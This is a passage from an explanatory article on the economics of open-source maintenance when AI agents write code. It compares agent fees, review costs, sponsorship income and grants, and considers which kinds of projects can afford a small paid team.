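A few people like Porzio can live on sponsorships, but most recipients get very little. Still, the averages show that grants large enough to pay a team reach only a few dozen projects, while the programme that reaches tens of thousands of people typically pays each of them for about a day's work a year.

### What agents cost to run

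Unlike volunteer work, an agent's work costs a project money. Tindle told GitHub that AutoGPT's most thorough test of a pull request uses eight agents, runs the whole program and uploads screenshots. The test costs so much that the project now runs it only on very small or very large changes.

AI fees depend on how heavily a developer uses agents. Cloudflare's week of rebuilding Next.js cost about $1,100 in AI fees. Someone who used agents that heavily for 48 weeks a year would pay about $53,000, which is 61% of a full-time developer's cost at the funding report's rate. Most maintainers would use far less. If an agent costs $200 a month and saves 20 hours of work a month, a company that pays developers $45 an hour would spend only $10 for each hour saved. A volunteer would need $2,400 a year for the same agent, and nine in ten maintainers earn $1,000 or less.

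Who writes the code also determines who pays for the agent. When an outsider's agent writes a good fix, the outsider has paid for it, which is why Tindle welcomes such contributions. A project that accepts only issues from outsiders has to pay for an agent to write every fix. But a project that accepts outside code and uses agents to review all of it also pays to review the bad submissions. If a review cost $5 and 100 pull requests arrived each week, the reviews would cost $26,000 a year, more than ESLint paid outside contributors in 2025.

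Projects that pay for work also have to decide which work qualifies. According to its AI policy, ESLint doesn't pay for AI-generated work, even when its own team members submit it. A team whose agents write most of its code would earn little under that rule unless the project paid for reviewing and making decisions, which are harder to measure than finished changes.

### Is a small team easier to fund?

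Critics of the small-team argument say it overlooks pay. In September 2026, six authors writing for the technology policy council of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, warned that AI tools are making open source harder to maintain and secure. According to Zorz, they blame both the extra reviewing and a lack of money. Many projects have no reliable income, and when they postpone maintenance, the security holes spread to everything built on them.

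The authors also want projects to put more resources into documentation, fundraising and finding out what users need, because people still have to decide what a project should do. Most users pay nothing, although without open source companies' software bills would be about 3.5 times as high, according to Harvard Business School research that the six authors cite. Agents reduce the cost of writing code, but they don't give companies a new reason to pay for judgment they already get for free.

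Supporters of small teams can reply that smaller teams cost less. Three full-time developers would cost about $259,000 a year and twenty about $1.7 million. ESLint's 2025 spending would have covered three but not twenty. Concentrating money also makes it more useful. The $24 million a year paid through GitHub Sponsors could pay about 280 people full time instead of giving 70,000 recipients an average of $340.

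The comparison works only if the project would have paid all twenty people. Most outside contributors take up a project's reviewing time but receive no wages from it, so replacing them with paid maintainers and agents can raise its spending while reducing the total effort. Heavy agent use would raise spending further. Three developers who each used $53,000 of AI a year would cost about $418,000 together, twice ESLint's income.

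Refusing outside code could also cut off the largest source of support. Employers contribute mainly through their staff's time. About a third of the answers in the funding survey named software that the employers' products depend on, which people outside the company often maintain. An employee can't easily help a project that closes every stranger's pull request. The employer could give money instead, but only 14% of the support in the survey was cash. Some of these employees are maintainers and could carry on, and a company can also hire the existing team, as Cloudflare did with Vite's. The team then gets paid, but the project is tied to one employer.

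### Which projects can pay a small team

Companies that sell a service around their open-source project are in the best position. Vercel can pay engineers and agents to maintain its AI SDK, and Supabase earns money when agents create databases on its hosting. Companies that sell something an agent can write, such as Tailwind's page components, are much less secure. The Open Source Endowment probably can't help them. It funds only nonprofit projects and excludes those with venture capital or direct corporate owners, according to Linuxiac's *Open Source Endowment Launches to Fund Critical FOSS Infrastructure*.

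Well-known tools that large companies use every day can raise enough money to pay a few people. ESLint, one of the most popular, pays for only about two full-time developers' work while spending its savings, so less popular tools probably can't pay for even that much.

Projects in a field with a committed funder, such as biology software or Rust's infrastructure, can pay a small team while the grant lasts. The science grants last two years, and a maintainer who leaves a job to take one needs to know how they will be paid when it ends.

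Volunteer projects with few chores may manage without pay. Balter revived his WordPress plugin even though he was still unpaid. Agents help small teams most on projects like these, provided the maintainer can afford them or someone donates access.

The hardest projects to fund are libraries used inside other programs, whose users have often never heard of them. They have no visitors to sell to and no brand to attract sponsors. Ordinary searches of a company's software can miss some components, called "phantom dependencies", so even a willing donor may not know whom to pay. Sentry and the Software Stewardship Lab are looking for maintainers of these components. The endowment's grants may go towards recruiting a second maintainer, which would have helped Lasse Collin when he ran XZ Utils almost alone. But its $39,000 a year would pay one developer for less than six months.
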